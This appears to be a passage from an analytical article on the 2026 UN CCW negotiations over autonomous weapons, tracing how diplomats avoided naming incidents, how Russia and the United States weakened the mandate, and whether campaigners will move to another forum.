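During the preparatory meeting, at least two governments mentioned the use of autonomous weapons in war. Ireland said the problems were becoming more acute "as such systems are increasingly employed on the battlefield". New Zealand said "we can see the development and use of autonomous weapons accelerating", according to the United Nations transcript of the previous day. Neither named a weapon, an army or an attack, and neither said that machines had targeted people, so their remarks would be true even if nobody had crossed the red line.

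This is surprising, because The New York Times had reported the strike in Zaporizhzhia two weeks before the meeting opened. Russia, whose forces launched the drone, attended the meeting.

Part of the explanation may be a condition Russia set at the start. It agreed to confirm the rules of procedure only if non-governmental organisations kept to their areas of expertise and made no accusations against member states, and said it would treat the decision as void if they didn't. The chair only took note of the remarks, so it isn't clear that the condition bound anyone. But the threat was credible, because Russia had made a similar demand two years earlier and the CCW's annual meeting had to go ahead informally. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes that dispute. A campaigner who mentioned the three deaths in Zaporizhzhia would have risked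 giving Russia an excuse to stop the meeting.

Governments could have raised these cases but had their own reasons not to. The CCW works by consensus, so a state that wants a treaty needs Russia's agreement and gains little by accusing it. Raising the Bakhmut test would have been even more awkward. It is the better example of a machine targeting people, but the evidence is thin, and the test involved Ukraine's army, which many of the treaty's European supporters are helping to arm. Saying that the world is "close" to the line lets diplomats press for a treaty without accusing either side in the war.

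### The week in November

Russia held up the review conference by objecting to the agenda on the first day. Even so, a clear majority supported a proposal early in the week to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, according to Løvold. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for negotiations, and about a dozen states backed a deadline of only one year.

The supporters then gave up one point after another to win over Russia and the United States. Løvold describes how the text changed:

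| When | What states would agree to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
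| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly rejected the 2:00 version because of the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates in the corridors said the head of its delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. By this account, Russia blocked the last compromise, while the United States had helped to weaken the earlier ones. The members adopted the final text by consensus, so the states that wanted a treaty accepted it too, presumably because the alternative was to leave with nothing.

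Diplomats had already attached meaning to the difference between the two verbs. In September New Zealand had spoken of moving "from discussion and elaboration to negotiation", which treats elaboration as a stage before negotiation. But UN usage is not consistent. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later that committee produced a treaty. Unlike the CCW under its new mandate, however, the committee had the advantage of a mandate that specified a convention and the ability to take decisions by vote if it failed to reach consensus.

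Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could view it positively or negatively, ABC News reported. Beatrice Fihn, who founded Lex International, saw it as two more years of delay.

Bot Mutiny repeats The Guardian's observation that the CCW has passed no new laws regulating weapons in 30 years. Its members adopted a protocol in 2003, but it deals mainly with clearing unexploded munitions after a war. The last weapon they tightened the rules on was the landmine, in 1996.

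### Whether the Red Cross still says "close"

The headings of the ICRC's later statements do not repeat the August warning. In October Spoljaric called on states to ensure that the future of warfare "is not handed over to machines". On 18 November the ICRC urged them to act now to "preserve" meaningful human control over the use of force. Six days later, after the talks had ended, Spoljaric addressed the UN Security Council. The ICRC (2026) wrote in the heading of that statement that no weapon should put fighting "beyond the limits of human control".

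A heading is weak evidence of a change of view. But all three are consistent with people still being in control, and none suggests that the ICRC now thinks an army has crossed the line.

The phrase "red line" returned in November, when Georgia Hinds, an ICRC legal adviser, told NPR that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm was "a moral red line that we cannot cross". Her wording is closer to that of 2023, a line "we must not cross", than to the August 2026 claim that the line has been crossed.

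Journalists were less careful, both understating and overstating what the drones do on their own. NPR wrote in the same article that humans remain in control "for now", which is hard to reconcile with a drone in Zaporizhzhia that had no link to an operator. Gault wrote that Russian drones in Ukraine were "deciding which humans to kill", although the best evidence is that the drone's software was looking for propane tanks.

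### Two more years, or another forum

The new mandate runs until 2028. Any member can block the result, and even an agreement might produce only voluntary guidelines. If members did agree on a binding protocol, governments would still have to ratify it, which usually takes years.

Some campaigners have therefore given up on the CCW. The Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) says that supporters must take the issue elsewhere, and Løvold agrees. One option is the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. Another is for willing states to negotiate by themselves.

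States went outside the CCW to ban landmines. After CCW members agreed only to tighten restrictions on the weapons in 1996, Canada invited governments to return in a little over a year to sign a complete ban, and 122 did. Norway started a similar process when CCW members failed to agree on cluster bombs, and it led to a treaty in 2008. In both cases, supporters accepted that some major military powers would not join so that they could get a clear rule.

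South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned in September that moving them out of the CCW would create rival forums and deepen divisions. A treaty made elsewhere would probably not bind Russia or the United States, and Ukraine might not join during the war. The treaty could still influence countries that stay out. The United States never joined the mine treaty but has used almost no anti-personnel mines since 1991, though it sent some to Ukraine in 2024.
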